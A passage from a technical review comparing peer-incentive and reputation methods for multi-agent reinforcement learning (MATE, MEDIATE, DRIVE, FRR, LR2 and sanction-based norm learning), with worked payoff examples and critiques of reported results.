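However, the table depends on what the agents expect. Two agents that have defected for a long time expect −2. When they defect again, they do as well as expected, so they swap tokens and each learns from −2 + 1 + 1 = 0. If agent 1 cooperated instead, it would get −3, send no token, receive one, and end up with −2, so the tokens would be rewarding mutual defection.

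This can't last, because MATE agents learn their expectations from reshaped rewards but check them against base rewards. Once the two defectors expect 0, a base reward of −2 is below what they expect, so they stop sending tokens. Cooperators who have learned to expect 1 stop for the same reason. PED-DQN's second network prevents this mismatch. In MATE, the condition on x therefore describes the incentives while agents are still trying both actions, but doesn't guarantee which action they eventually settle on.

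### What MATE achieved

Phan and colleagues ran every method 20 times. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE agents reached the highest total reward, as did LIO and LOLA, a method in which each agent anticipates its opponent's next learning step. The LIO and LOLA scores come from those methods' own papers. Ordinary learners and gifting agents converged to mutual defection. So did a version of MATE whose agents compare each reward with their average so far and ignore the future, so MATE's results depend heavily on which check its agents use.

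MATE earned the highest total reward in Coin with both two and four players, and LIO came second. In the two-player game, LIO's total was close to LOLA's, but LIO's agents took fewer coins of their own colour. Phan and colleagues read this as a sign that one LIO agent collected most of the coins and rewarded the other for staying away.

In Harvest with six agents, nearly all the methods did about equally well. With twelve agents, ordinary learners, gifting agents and LIO agents improved at first and then declined as they began to shoot one another. MATE stayed stable, earned the highest total reward and split it most equally among agents.

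These results used a token of 1. In four-player Coin, tokens of 0.25, 0.5, 2 and 4 all brought less total reward than LIO, and even less than random movement. A small token fails because it can't offset the gain from taking someone else's coin. A large one fails because it makes up for the victim's loss, so the victim accepts. Suppose a player takes another's coin and gains 1, while the owner, who had expected 0, loses 2. With a token of 1, the owner is still at −1 and objects, so the taker learns from 1 − 1 = 0. With a token of 4, the owner is at +2 and accepts, so the taker learns from 1 + 4 = 5. In training, Phan and colleagues often saw a single agent "bribe" the others to move elsewhere and then collect the coins itself.

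In twelve-agent Harvest, the choice of token value mattered less, and values of 0.5, 1 and 2 all worked well. With a token of 4, two nearby agents can each earn up to 8 by exchanging tokens, while an apple is worth 1. Most agents stopped pursuing apples, and the greedy picking came mainly from agents with no exchange partner in view.

*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, from the same Munich research group, repeated the small games with agents whose Q-values came from simulated quantum circuits. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE agents cooperated with each other on over 87% of steps. This suggests the rule doesn't depend on one kind of learner, though the test covered only two-player games.

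### Agreeing on a token: MEDIATE

Choosing a good token value x requires knowing the payoffs. In *MEDIATE*, Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024) first measured how much the choice matters. A token of 1 worked well in Coin with two, four and six players, but the range of good values narrowed as players were added, and 1.5 did better with more players. When the researchers multiplied all rewards by 0.1, a token of 1 failed. In a test with two players, cooperation was highest when both used 1 or both used 2, and fell when one used 1 and the other 2. An agent with a larger token has more influence on its partner than the partner has on it.

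MEDIATE therefore has two parts. One lets each agent work out a token for itself, and the other makes the agents agree.

Every agent starts with a token of 0.1. After each epoch of ten episodes, it compares its typical value estimate with that of the previous epoch and changes its token by

0.1 × (relative change in the value estimate) × (size of the lowest reward seen so far)

If the estimate rises from 10 to 12 and the lowest reward so far is −2, the token grows by 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04. If all rewards were a tenth as large, the relative change would still be 0.2 but the lowest reward would be −0.2, so the token would grow by 0.004. The adjustments therefore scale in proportion to the rewards. A token can't fall below zero.

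The formula contains neither P − S nor T − R, so the token doesn't necessarily satisfy MATE's condition. The token stops changing once the value estimates settle, whether or not it meets that condition. The tokens converged within about 1,000 epochs, but this shows only that the estimates had stopped changing.

The agents use additive secret sharing to agree on one value without revealing their own. Each agent splits its token into random pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and sends one to each of the other agents. Every agent then announces the sum of the pieces it holds. The following invented example uses tokens of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.5.

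| | Piece held by agent 1 | Piece held by agent 2 | Piece held by agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From agent 1 (token 0.8) | 0.5 | −0.9 | 1.2 |
| From agent 2 (token 1.0) | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| From agent 3 (token 1.5) | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Sum announced | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The announced sums add up to 3.3, so all three agents use the average of 1.1. Agent 2 saw only one piece of agent 1's token and cannot infer anything about the whole token from it. In Harvest, agents can reach only those nearby, so they pass the labelled sums from neighbour to neighbour over several steps.

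In the *isolated* version, an agent uses the agreed token in exchanges but keeps updating its private one. In the *synchronised* version, the agreed token replaces the private one before each update. Altmann and colleagues also tested agents that adjusted their tokens without any agreement. These are the final averages over eight runs:

| Method | Two-player Coin, rewards × 0.1 (share of own-colour coins) | Six-player Coin (share of own-colour coins) | Harvest (total reward) |
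|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIATE, synchronised | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1212 |
| MEDIATE, isolated | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1232 |
| Adjusted tokens, no agreement | 0.86 | 0.18 | 1204 |
| MATE with a token of 1 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1177 |
| LIO | 0.69 | 0.17 | 1192 |
| Ordinary learners | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1220 |

With two players and small rewards, most of the improvement over MATE came from adjusting the token. With six players, adjusting the token without agreement was hardly better than using no incentives, and the improvement came from adding agreement. Players using the best version still took as many coins of the wrong colour as of the right one, though a player that ignores colours would take its own only one time in six (0.17). The best version's reported margin of ±0.16 also overlaps with MATE's result.

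In Harvest, none of these incentives clearly helped. Ordinary learners earned more than MATE agents, and MEDIATE's lead over ordinary learners was smaller than the ±25 margin on the ordinary learners' result. This is hard to reconcile with the clear advantage that Phan and colleagues reported for MATE with twelve agents. The discrepancy may be partly due to the penalty for every time step, which is listed as 0.1 in the MEDIATE paper and 0.01 in the MATE article.

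In the quantum experiments, MEDIATE agents cooperated with each other on 73–83% of steps in the Prisoner's Dilemma, slightly less than MATE agents. The MEDIATE tokens settled at about 0.7. With the payoffs above, that is large enough to keep mutual cooperation stable but too small to make cooperating with a defector worthwhile.

*Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026) proposes a different way of adapting the token. Agents share how much their own situation has improved and penalise themselves when rewards are unequal. The paper reports that this method learned faster than MATE in a game with four agents.

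### DRIVE: exchanging reward differences

Altmann and colleagues introduced DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange) in a 2026 paper. Its agents exchange values calculated from their own rewards, so no one has to choose a token. An agent that did at least as well as expected sends its neighbours the reward it just received. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own average reward in the current epoch and sends back the difference. The first agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

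With several neighbours, an agent takes the smallest difference on each side:

r̂ᵢ = rᵢ − (smallest difference i sent) + (smallest difference i received)

Suppose agent 1 has defected on agent 2 at every step of the current epoch, and earlier experience led agent 2 to expect more than it is getting. The payoffs are the same as before.

1. Agent 1 receives T = 0, which is at least what it expected, so it sends 0 to agent 2. Agent 2 receives S = −3 and sends no request.
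2. Agent 2's average is −3. It computes −3 − 0 = −3 and sends this back.
3. Agent 1 learns from 0 − 3 = −3, and agent 2 learns from −3 + 3 = 0.

The exchange swaps the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited: agent 1 gets T + (S − T) = S, and agent 2 gets S − (S − T) = T. When both agents do the same thing throughout, their rewards and averages are equal, so the differences are zero and the rewards don't change. Against a cooperator, an agent now gets −1 for cooperating and −3 for defecting. Against a defector, it gets 0 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. Each agent in effect learns from its partner's payoff, which it always raises by cooperating.

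The full swap requires a victim whose average has already fallen to S. In general, a defector that sends a request ends up with the victim's average, since T + (average − T) = average. Suppose two agents cooperate for nine steps and agent 1 defects on the tenth. Agent 2's average is then (−9 − 3)/10 = −1.2, so agent 1 learns from −1.2 instead of −1, which is a small penalty. Agent 1 receives a further penalty on the eleventh step, when both cooperate again. Because its average is now higher than agent 2's, it learns from about −1.27. Altmann and colleagues use averages on purpose, so that one unlucky step doesn't trigger a large transfer. However, their theorem that cooperation is always the better choice assumes a fully exploited victim, so it doesn't cover the first few defections.

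The minimum has the same purpose as in MATE. The neighbour with the lowest average sets the penalty, so a defector's penalty doesn't shrink as the group grows. Altmann and colleagues warn that a mean or a sum would weaken that neighbour's influence.

DRIVE also reacts to differences in reward that involve no harm. Suppose agent A gets a reward of 1 for picking an apple that nobody else could have reached, in a patch that will grow back. Its neighbour B has averaged 0.1 and gets nothing on this step. B sends back 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so A learns from a reward of 0.1 instead of 1, and B from 0.9 instead of 0. Under PED-DQN, B would have sent roughly zero, because its own step went as expected. Altmann and colleagues say that DRIVE avoids confusing legitimate differences with exploitation, but the formula separates the two only by averaging over time.

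### What happens when all rewards change scale

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c and adding a constant b preserves the order T > R > P > S, so the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. DRIVE's reward differences grow by a factor of c, since b cancels in the subtraction. Cooperation therefore remains the better choice after the swap.

When all payoffs are multiplied by c, the minimum token in MATE becomes c · max{P − S, (T − R)/3}. With c = 5, the payoffs are R = −5, S = −15, T = 0 and P = −10, so the token would have to be at least 5. With a token of 1, cooperating with a defector brings −15 + 1 = −14, while defecting brings −10. Shrinking the rewards never violates this condition, but the token can then outweigh a player's losses. In Coin with all rewards multiplied by 0.1, a player that loses 0.2 and receives a token of 1 comes out ahead, so it never objects.

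LIO has a similar limit. Altmann and colleagues capped its incentives at 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent gains c by defecting, so an incentive cannot offset that gain when c exceeds 3.

Inequity aversion should still work when rewards are rescaled, because its penalties are proportional to reward differences. It failed in the comparison because the penalty for earning more than others was too small. Altmann and colleagues took their weights from Hughes and colleagues, with α = 5 for earning less than others and β = 0.05 for earning more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects on a cooperator then gets 0 − 0.05 × 3 = −0.15, which is still better than the −1 for cooperating, while its victim gets −3 − 5 × 3 = −18. β would have to exceed ⅓ to make defecting on a cooperator worse than cooperating. The poor results therefore reflect these weights more than inequity aversion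 itself.

The invariance proof for DRIVE assumes that c and b are the same for every agent. If one agent's rewards are in the tens and another's are between 0 and 1, DRIVE compares them as if they were in the same unit. The agent with the larger rewards then looks like an exploiter whatever it does. The assumption excludes many of the semi-cooperative tasks that motivated PED-DQN, such as the two drones with different priorities.

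### DRIVE against MATE, LIO and inequity aversion

Altmann and colleagues compared the methods in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in Coin with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. They trained each method 20 times for 4,000 epochs of ten episodes. All agents used the same basic learning algorithm, which rescales an agent's returns in every epoch to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Changing the scale of the rewards therefore doesn't affect ordinary learners, and any harm it does to the other methods comes from their incentives.

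With unchanged rewards, DRIVE had little advantage over MATE. It was competitive in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the two methods tied for the highest rate of collecting own-colour coins in two-player Coin. DRIVE was slightly more cooperative in four-player Coin, and MATE was slightly more cooperative in Harvest. The Harvest measure was how late in the episode agents picked apples, on average, not the number they picked.

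The researchers then changed the rewards during training in four ways. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the smallest token that satisfies MATE's condition equals the factor in the second column, and MATE's token stayed at 1.

| Change | Factor applied to the rewards |
|---|---|
| Linear increase | rises from 1 to 5 |
| Exponential decay | falls from 1 to about 0.02 |
| Stepwise increase | starts at 10 and rises by 1 every 1,000 epochs |
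| Damped wave | swings between zero and a shrinking maximum, and touches zero near epochs 785, 2,356 and 3,927 |

The first three changes had no significant effect on DRIVE. Under the damped wave, its cooperation occasionally dipped but quickly recovered. The dips came when the factor was close to zero, because all four payoffs are then nearly equal and the agents have hardly any dilemma to learn from.

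MATE sustained cooperation only in Harvest under the linear increase. Everywhere else its cooperation fell substantially, in some cases below that of ordinary learners, and it did not recover from the dips that the wave caused. It did badly even under exponential decay, where a token of 1 always satisfies the condition, so tokens that are too large harm cooperation. LIO was robust to every change in four-player Coin but deteriorated in the other games. Inequity aversion never beat ordinary learners in either version of Coin.

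In Harvest, Altmann and colleagues also counted how many agents were free to act at any time because nobody had shot them. MATE did better than DRIVE on this measure under every change except the stepwise increase.

These experiments show that an untuned rule can match or outperform a learned incentive function, at least when all agents follow the rule and measure their rewards on the same scale. They don't show that DRIVE is better than other adaptive schemes. Altmann and colleagues cite MEDIATE, which adjusts its token to the size of the rewards, but did not include it in the comparison. They also left out PED-DQN, whose evaluations should grow and shrink with the rewards once each agent's value estimates have caught up.

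## Can reputation decide whose evaluations count?

PED-DQN gives every peer's evaluation the same weight, while MATE and DRIVE let the least satisfied neighbour set the penalty. None of them checks whether an evaluation is reliable. A peer that has just begun learning has inaccurate expectations, and a compromised peer may send numbers unrelated to its experience. Agents could use reputation scores to decide whose evaluations to count. Reputation could also apply to the agent receiving the evaluations, reducing the reward it learns from if its reputation is bad.

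### Keeping the four best-rated neighbours

Raissouni and colleagues designed Filtered Reward Reshaping (FRR) to ignore unreliable peers. Its agents send the temporal-difference error φ, as in PED-DQN. Each agent also has a reputation, which combines trust and competency.

Trust records whether two agents have cooperated. It starts at 0 and changes at every step by exponential smoothing:

new trust = (1 − λ) · old trust + λ · (1 if the two agents cooperated, otherwise 0)

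With λ = 0.1, ten cooperative steps in a row raise trust to 0.65, and one selfish step then lowers it to 0.59. An agent that saves its energy while others hunt counts as selfish.

Competency is 1/φ. Errors shrink as an agent learns, so Raissouni and colleagues treat a small error as a sign of a well-trained agent. Reputation is a weighted sum:

reputation = w₁ · (average trust) + w₂ · (1/φ)

An agent averages the signals of the four neighbours with the highest reputations, ignores the rest, and adds the result to its base reward.

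The competency formula can remove the most important signals. Suppose a hunter blocks neighbour E's way to a prey, while four other neighbours do slightly better than expected in that step.

| Neighbour | Signal φ | Competency 1/φ | Does the signal count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 10 | yes |
| B | 0.2 | 5 | yes |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | yes |
| D | 1 | 1 | yes |
| E | −4 | −0.25 | no |

The average of all five signals is −0.44, but the average of the top four is 0.45, so the filter turns a penalty into a bonus. Trust may not help E either, because with equal weights E's reputation would be 0.75 even with full trust, below D's reputation of 1 with no trust.

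Tiny differences in the signal determine the ranking near zero. A signal of 0.01 gives a competency of 100, a signal of −0.01 gives −100, and competency is undefined for a signal of zero. Negative signals are ranked in the reverse of the order the method intends, with −4 above −0.01.

Using the absolute error would correct the order, but E would still come last, with a competency of 0.25. A large error can mean that an agent predicts badly or that something unusual has just happened to it. Averaging the error over many steps would distinguish these cases better than using only the latest error. Raissouni and colleagues describe no such safeguard, though their code may contain one.

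### A bonus for staying close

FRR also rewards agents for keeping neighbours in view, so that they can exchange signals. It divides the number of visible neighbours by the visible area to get a density d, and adds the bonus γ · d(new) − d(old).

This is potential-based shaping, so the bonuses largely cancel over an episode. Raissouni and colleagues' formula rewards an agent for joining its neighbours, although they describe the reward as being for staying near them. If the density stays the same after the agent joins, the bonus is (γ − 1) · d, which is slightly negative.

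While agents are still exploring, FRR drops the negative bonuses and multiplies the positive ones by 0.9/√(1 + n), where n is the number of successful collaborations with the neighbours. The factor falls from 0.9 to 0.45 after three collaborations, which encourages agents to seek out unfamiliar partners. But without negative bonuses to cancel the positive ones, an agent could repeatedly leave and rejoin a group, collecting a bonus each time.

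### How FRR compared with PED-DQN

Raissouni and colleagues tested FRR in a game where hunters must completely surround a prey to catch it while conserving their batteries. On a 13 × 13 grid with 20 hunters and 19 prey, FRR earned 78% more reward than independent learners and 16% more than PED-DQN. PED-DQN therefore earned about 53% more than independent learners, so most of the improvement came with peer evaluations and the rest with FRR's additions. In the 23-hunter game described earlier, FRR caught 96 prey at its peak, six more than PED-DQN.

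Keeping four neighbours worked better than keeping two, six, eight or ten. Performance improved at each step as the researchers added the reputation filter, then the density bonus, then the factor that favours unfamiliar partners.

This test doesn't clearly show that reputation helps, because the paper describes its starting point in two ways. In one passage, agents averaged their neighbours' signals without a filter, and in another they used only the neighbours with the lowest signals. The comparison with PED-DQN doesn't clearly show it either, because FRR also adds a density bonus and uses one network instead of two. The filter might help for a different reason than the researchers suggest. It favours small positive signals, which would make the reshaped reward less noisy whether or not their senders were competent. The researchers don't state how many training runs they averaged.

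They also offer a proof that learning is stable, but it assumes from the start that every agent's policy converges to its optimal policy. A later step is meant to show that the Q-values always move closer to their optimal values. It assumes that all the Q-values start too low, and it replaces each temporal-difference error with its absolute value, which treats every update as an increase. But when the error is negative, the update lowers the estimate, and an estimate that was already too low moves further from its optimal value.

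Raissouni and colleagues justify the filter by citing deceptive peers and cyber-attacks, but every hunter in the reported experiments follows the algorithm and sends its real error. There is little reason to expect the filter to protect against a hunter that sends a false one, because an agent's competency depends on the number it sends. A neighbour that always sent 0.01 would have a competency of 100, and four such neighbours could fill every place in the filter and exclude everyone else.

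*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a reputation that depends on verified reports. An agent with v valid and f false reports has the reputation

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

An agent's reputation starts at ⅔, and four false reports lower it to 0.29. When an agent reports another, its reputation is added to the accused agent's suspicion score, which triggers a check only once it reaches a threshold. An agent that makes four true and four false reports still has a reputation of 0.55, so in a stricter version a false report lowers reputation several times more than a valid one raises it. The scheme requires someone who can verify reports. PED-DQN's signals are difficult to verify because they depend on what the sender privately expected.

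### Reputation that scales an agent's own reward

*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Learning with Reputation Reward (LR2), a method in which an agent's reputation changes its own reward. In the main experiments, 400 agents occupy a square grid whose opposite edges connect, and play a two-player game with each of their four neighbours.

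Every agent has two policies. The *dilemma policy* sees the agent's own reputation and those of its neighbours, and chooses whether to cooperate or defect. The *evaluation policy* sees what the neighbours did and gives each of them a score, where 1 is good and 0 is bad. An agent's reputation P is a running average of the scores it receives, and the agent learns from

r̂ = r · [w + (1 − w) · P]

Here r is the agent's total base reward from the four games. The agent keeps all of r if its reputation is 1 and only the share w if its reputation is 0. At w = 1, reputation has no effect on the reward.

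The evaluation policy learns in much the same way as LIO's incentive function. An agent scores its neighbours, they learn from those scores, and the policy then learns from how they treat the agent. Each agent also receives a penalty when it scores a neighbour differently from other agents.

The formula for the benefit to the scorer can't work as printed. It sums the differences between the payoff from each neighbour and the average payoff per neighbour, and that sum is always zero. Only the penalty for disagreement would remain, so agents would learn to agree with each other on arbitrary scores. The code presumably keeps the differences separate.

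Ren and colleagues compared LR2 with agents that saw only their neighbours' past actions, and with agents that saw reputations but learned from unchanged rewards. Mutual cooperation earned 1 and mutual defection earned 0. As before, a lone defector earned T and its partner earned S. The last three columns show the share of cooperative actions after training, averaged over five runs.

| Game | T, S | No reputation | Reputation visible, rewards unchanged | LR2 |
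|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.1, −0.1 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.3, −0.3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Snowdrift | 1.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Snowdrift | 1.3, 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.9, −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.7, −0.3 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Seeing reputations was enough in five of the six games. Changing the rewards made a large difference only in the harder Prisoner's Dilemma.

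A moderate penalty for disagreeing about reputations increased cooperation, which was highest at a penalty weight of 0.2. At the strongest temptation in that test, a weight of 1 gave the worst result.

### Do cooperators need to form clusters?

Early in training, LR2 agents can't yet tell good behaviour from bad, and defectors spread across the grid. The surviving cooperators are mostly in clusters, which grow once agents learn to give defectors low scores. Ren and colleagues conclude that LR2 works partly by helping cooperators cluster.

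The reward formula shows why it matters who an agent interacts with. Suppose T is 1.33, S is −0.33, w is 0.6, cooperators have a reputation of 1, and defectors have a reputation of 0.

| Cooperating neighbours | Reshaped reward for cooperating | Base reward for defecting | Reshaped reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 2.66 | 1.60 |
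| 3 | 2.67 | 3.99 | 2.39 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 5.32 | 3.19 |

An agent does better by cooperating only if at least three of its neighbours cooperate. A lone cooperator's reputation doesn't help it, because the formula multiplies its loss by 1. A bad reputation would shrink the loss to −0.79.

The same calculation requires two cooperating neighbours at w = 0.5 and all four at w = 0.7. In the experiments at this temptation, cooperation was 0.98 at w = 0.5, 0.55 at w = 0.6 and 0.04 at w = 0.7. The calculation is only a rough guide, though. With T raised to 1.37, it requires three cooperating neighbours at both of the lower weights, yet cooperation was 0.92 at w = 0.5 and 0.15 at w = 0.6.

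Ren and colleagues also tried other arrangements, and these show that LR2 can work without clusters:

| Arrangement | T = 1.30 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, 3 neighbours | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Grid, 4 neighbours | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| Grid, 8 neighbours | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Mixed population, 1 opponent per round | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Mixed population, 4 opponents per round | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mixed population, 8 opponents per round | 0.00 | 0.00 |

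Agents in a mixed population have no fixed neighbours, so cooperators can't protect themselves by forming clusters. Even so, agents with four opponents cooperated more in a mixed population than on the grid. The number of opponents mattered much more than the arrangement, and LR2 failed with eight opponents in both.

### Is it worth learning how to judge?

LR2's agents learn their own standards, but a fixed rule did almost as well on the four-neighbour grid. Image scoring, the simplest rule, rates every cooperator good and every defector bad. Simple standing is more lenient because an agent can defect on a partner with a bad reputation without being rated bad.

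| Way of judging | T = 1.30 | T = 1.33 | T = 1.35 | T = 1.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR2 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Image scoring | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Simple standing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Ren and colleagues write that LR2 consistently outperformed the fixed rules, but one of those rules, simple standing, did better in the two settings with the strongest temptation to defect. Two stricter rules produced almost no cooperation. Learning to judge therefore adds little in a game where cooperation is a labelled action. It could matter more in a game like Harvest, where nobody can specify in advance which apples an agent should leave, but they didn't test LR2 there.

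LR2 also defines a high reputation as good in advance, because its formula converts reputation into reward. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes agents less adaptable. In their method, COOPER, reputation never changes the reward. An agent combines its neighbours' opinions of its next partner, uses the result to choose an action, and revises its own opinion of the partner after the game. It learns all three steps from base rewards, with an extra term that pulls its opinions towards its neighbours' average. In groups of ten playing a donation game and Coin, shared standards and cooperation emerged together.

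*Gossip Agents* (2026) also has agents pass opinions to each other over a changing network, but it combines those opinions into a reputation that does shape rewards.

### Learning what the group punishes

Agents can also learn standards from one another's punishments. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) assumes that every agent can see a record of each occasion when one agent could have punished another, what the first agent saw at that moment, and whether it punished. Agents don't share their rewards or policies.

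Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict whether the group would punish what the agent sees. It then gets a bonus for punishing when the classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it doesn't. The bonus gives agents an incentive to enforce a norm even when doing so earns no base reward.

The researchers tested this with 16 agents in a berry-growing game. Berries come in red, green and blue, and agents can replant them in another colour. The more berries of one colour there are, the faster that colour grows, so the group does best by settling on one. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. Each agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so others can recognise free-riders.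 Agents punish with a beam that freezes its target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards takes away 10 points.

Over 20 runs, agents with the classifier concentrated more on one colour than ordinary learners did, and earned more in total. The improvement came from whom they punished, since they didn't punish less overall. The method also raised the group's reward in a version of Clean Up where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to remove.

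However, the classifier reinforces whatever pattern appears first. If agents plant blue early and punish those who don't, blue becomes the norm, even though no agent prefers it. Several runs ended with mostly blue berries.

A rough calculation shows how such a norm affects the group's reward. Under the game's growth rule, planting a single colour produces about three times as many berries as planting an even mix. If all agents share the berries equally, the average value of a berry is 1.33 in an even mix, 1 if all are blue, and 1.5 if all are red or all are green. For each berry that would grow in an even mix, the group's total reward is therefore 1.33 with the mix, 3 with all blue, and 4.5 with all red or all green. A bad norm can be much better than none, which makes it harder to abandon. Other agents punish an agent that starts planting red, and its few red berries grow slowly.

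The training method may make a bad norm more persistent. Vinitsky and colleagues stop training the classifier partway through because the group's reward otherwise rises early and then falls. It may fall because agents stop doing what the group punishes, so the classifier gets no new examples of that behavior and becomes worse at identifying it. But once the classifier's training stops, agents keep earning rewards for enforcing the old norm, even if circumstances change.

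Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the public record. Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games the method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms. The classifier predicts who will be punished, whether or not they have done harm. In the berry game, agents also fire at competitors to get to a berry first, and those shots enter the record as disapproval.

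## What happens when an agent ignores its peers' evaluations?

These methods don't force an agent to learn from its reshaped reward. A free-rider learns only from its base reward, while signals still influence its peers. Other agents may stop sending signals, either deliberately or because of a bad connection. Free-riding is more harmful than silence, at least in a two-player game, because a silent agent also loses its influence over its partner.

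### A free-rider in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Agent 1 follows PED-DQN in the same Prisoner's Dilemma as before, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. Agent 2 always defects and ignores the signals it receives, but still sends honest ones. Hostallero and colleagues didn't test this case, but we can work it out from their formula. We assume that β is 1 and that agent 2 has come to expect a reward of 4.

| Agent 1's action | Agent 1's base reward | Signal from agent 2 | Agent 1's reshaped reward |
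|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 |
| defects | 1 | 1 − 4 = −3 | −2 |

Agent 1 still prefers to cooperate whenever β exceeds ⅓, because cooperating raises its reshaped reward by 3β − 1. It therefore earns 0 in every round, while the free-rider earns 4. Two independent learners would have earned 1 each.

The method works because its signals make cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does, so agent 1 cooperates even with a partner that always defects. Since 3β − 1 doesn't depend on the partner's action, no value of β makes an agent cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Remembering earlier rounds wouldn't help agent 1 either, because cooperating with this partner has the higher reshaped reward after any history.

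Agent 1's Mission DQN learns that cooperating with this partner is worth 1 less than defecting. Agent 1 could use this information to protect itself, but only its Action DQN chooses actions. Anyone monitoring the signals would also miss the problem, because Agent 1 has learned to expect 0 and gets 0, so it sends signals of 0.

Now suppose each agent has an owner who decides whether it complies. If both agents comply, they earn 3 each. If only one complies, it earns 0 and the other earns 4. If neither complies, they earn 1 each. These are the payoffs of the original game, so the owners now face the same dilemma in choosing a learning rule that the agents faced in choosing an action.

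Social welfare is 4 when one agent free-rides and 2 under mutual defection, so researchers who report only the group's total reward could count free-riding as a partial success.

The free-rider has to keep sending signals. If it stopped, agent 1's reshaped reward would equal its base reward, agent 1 would learn to defect, and both would earn 1.

One free-rider does less damage in a larger group. In the public goods game with eight players and a multiplier of 2, each contributor gets k/4 when k players contribute, and each free-rider gets 1 + k/4. With one free-rider, the contributors get 1.75 each and the free-rider gets 2.75, so everyone still gets more than the 1 they would get if nobody contributed. With five free-riders, the three contributors get only 0.75 each, but they keep contributing if β is above 3.

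### The same free-rider under DRIVE

DRIVE has the same weakness. Suppose agent 2 always defects and sends its requests as the protocol requires, but learns from its base reward. It earns 4, as it expected, so it sends a request of 4. Agent 1 has averaged 0, so it answers with 0 − 4 = −4 and subtracts this from its own reward, which means it learns from a reward of 0 − (−4) = 4.

If agent 1 always defected instead, both agents would earn 1, so their rewards would not differ and agent 1 would learn from a reward of 1. It therefore keeps cooperating. Agent 1 learns as if agent 2 had given it its gains, but agent 2 discards the −4 and keeps its base reward of 4.

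This result follows from DRIVE's long-run payoff matrix, though Altmann and colleagues don't discuss it. They consider agents that withhold requests, withhold responses, send false messages or don't communicate at all. Their appendix states that for a defector to be penalised, it must send requests and at least one neighbour must answer truthfully. The free-rider above meets both conditions, but the penalty fails because it also depends on the defector learning from the answer.

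### Withheld requests and responses

A defector that sends no requests gets no responses, so it avoids the penalty. In the two-player game, it still gains no stable advantage. Without its requests, agent 1 gets no compensation. If agent 1 sends no requests either, as Altmann and colleagues assume for an exploited agent, its reward is 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Agent 1 therefore starts to defect, and the first defector's reward falls from 4 to 1. Altmann and colleagues give a different reason, that the defector also gives up the benefits of mutual shaping. This reason is weak because a free-rider has no use for a better reshaped reward.

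A missing response matters most when there is only one victim. If that victim doesn't respond, the defector keeps its reward of 4. With two victims whose average rewards are 0 and 1, the responses would be −4 and −3, and the defector would add the lower one to its reward and learn from 4 − 4 = 0. If the first victim's response is missing, the defector still learns from 4 − 3 = 1.

Altmann and colleagues generalise this to any network of agents. They require the compliant agents to form a *dominating set*, which normally means that every agent outside the set has at least one neighbour in it. Their formula also requires every compliant agent to have a compliant neighbour.

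The difference matters in a ring of eight agents, where each can communicate only with its two neighbours. Agents 1, 4 and 7 form a dominating set in the usual sense, but if agent 1 defected, no compliant agent would answer its requests, because its neighbours are agents 2 and 8. The formula needs at least four compliant agents, for example 1, 2, 5 and 6. Their positions also matter, since agents 1 to 4 would leave agents 6 and 7 without a compliant neighbour.

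Altmann and colleagues conclude that DRIVE's incentives weaken gradually as more agents stop complying. They present this as analysis and report no experiments with non-compliant agents. They also acknowledge that no scheme based on self-reported signals can punish an agent that always defects and never sends requests.

### MATE with one deviating agent

Phan and colleagues tested MATE in four-player Coin and twelve-player Harvest with one agent replaced by a deviator. The deviator broke the protocol in one of three ways, each of which let it avoid the penalty for a rejected request. They set the token to 1 and did 20 training runs.

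| Deviation | Sends requests | Answers requests | Learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | no | no | its base reward |
| Request | no | yes | its base reward plus the largest request received |
| Response | yes | yes | its base reward plus the largest request received |

In Coin, every deviation lowered the group's total reward, and the complete deviation did the most harm. The group still did better than ordinary learners and took a larger share of coins of its own colours. It earned slightly more than a group of LIO agents when the deviator only ignored responses, but less when the deviator sent no requests.

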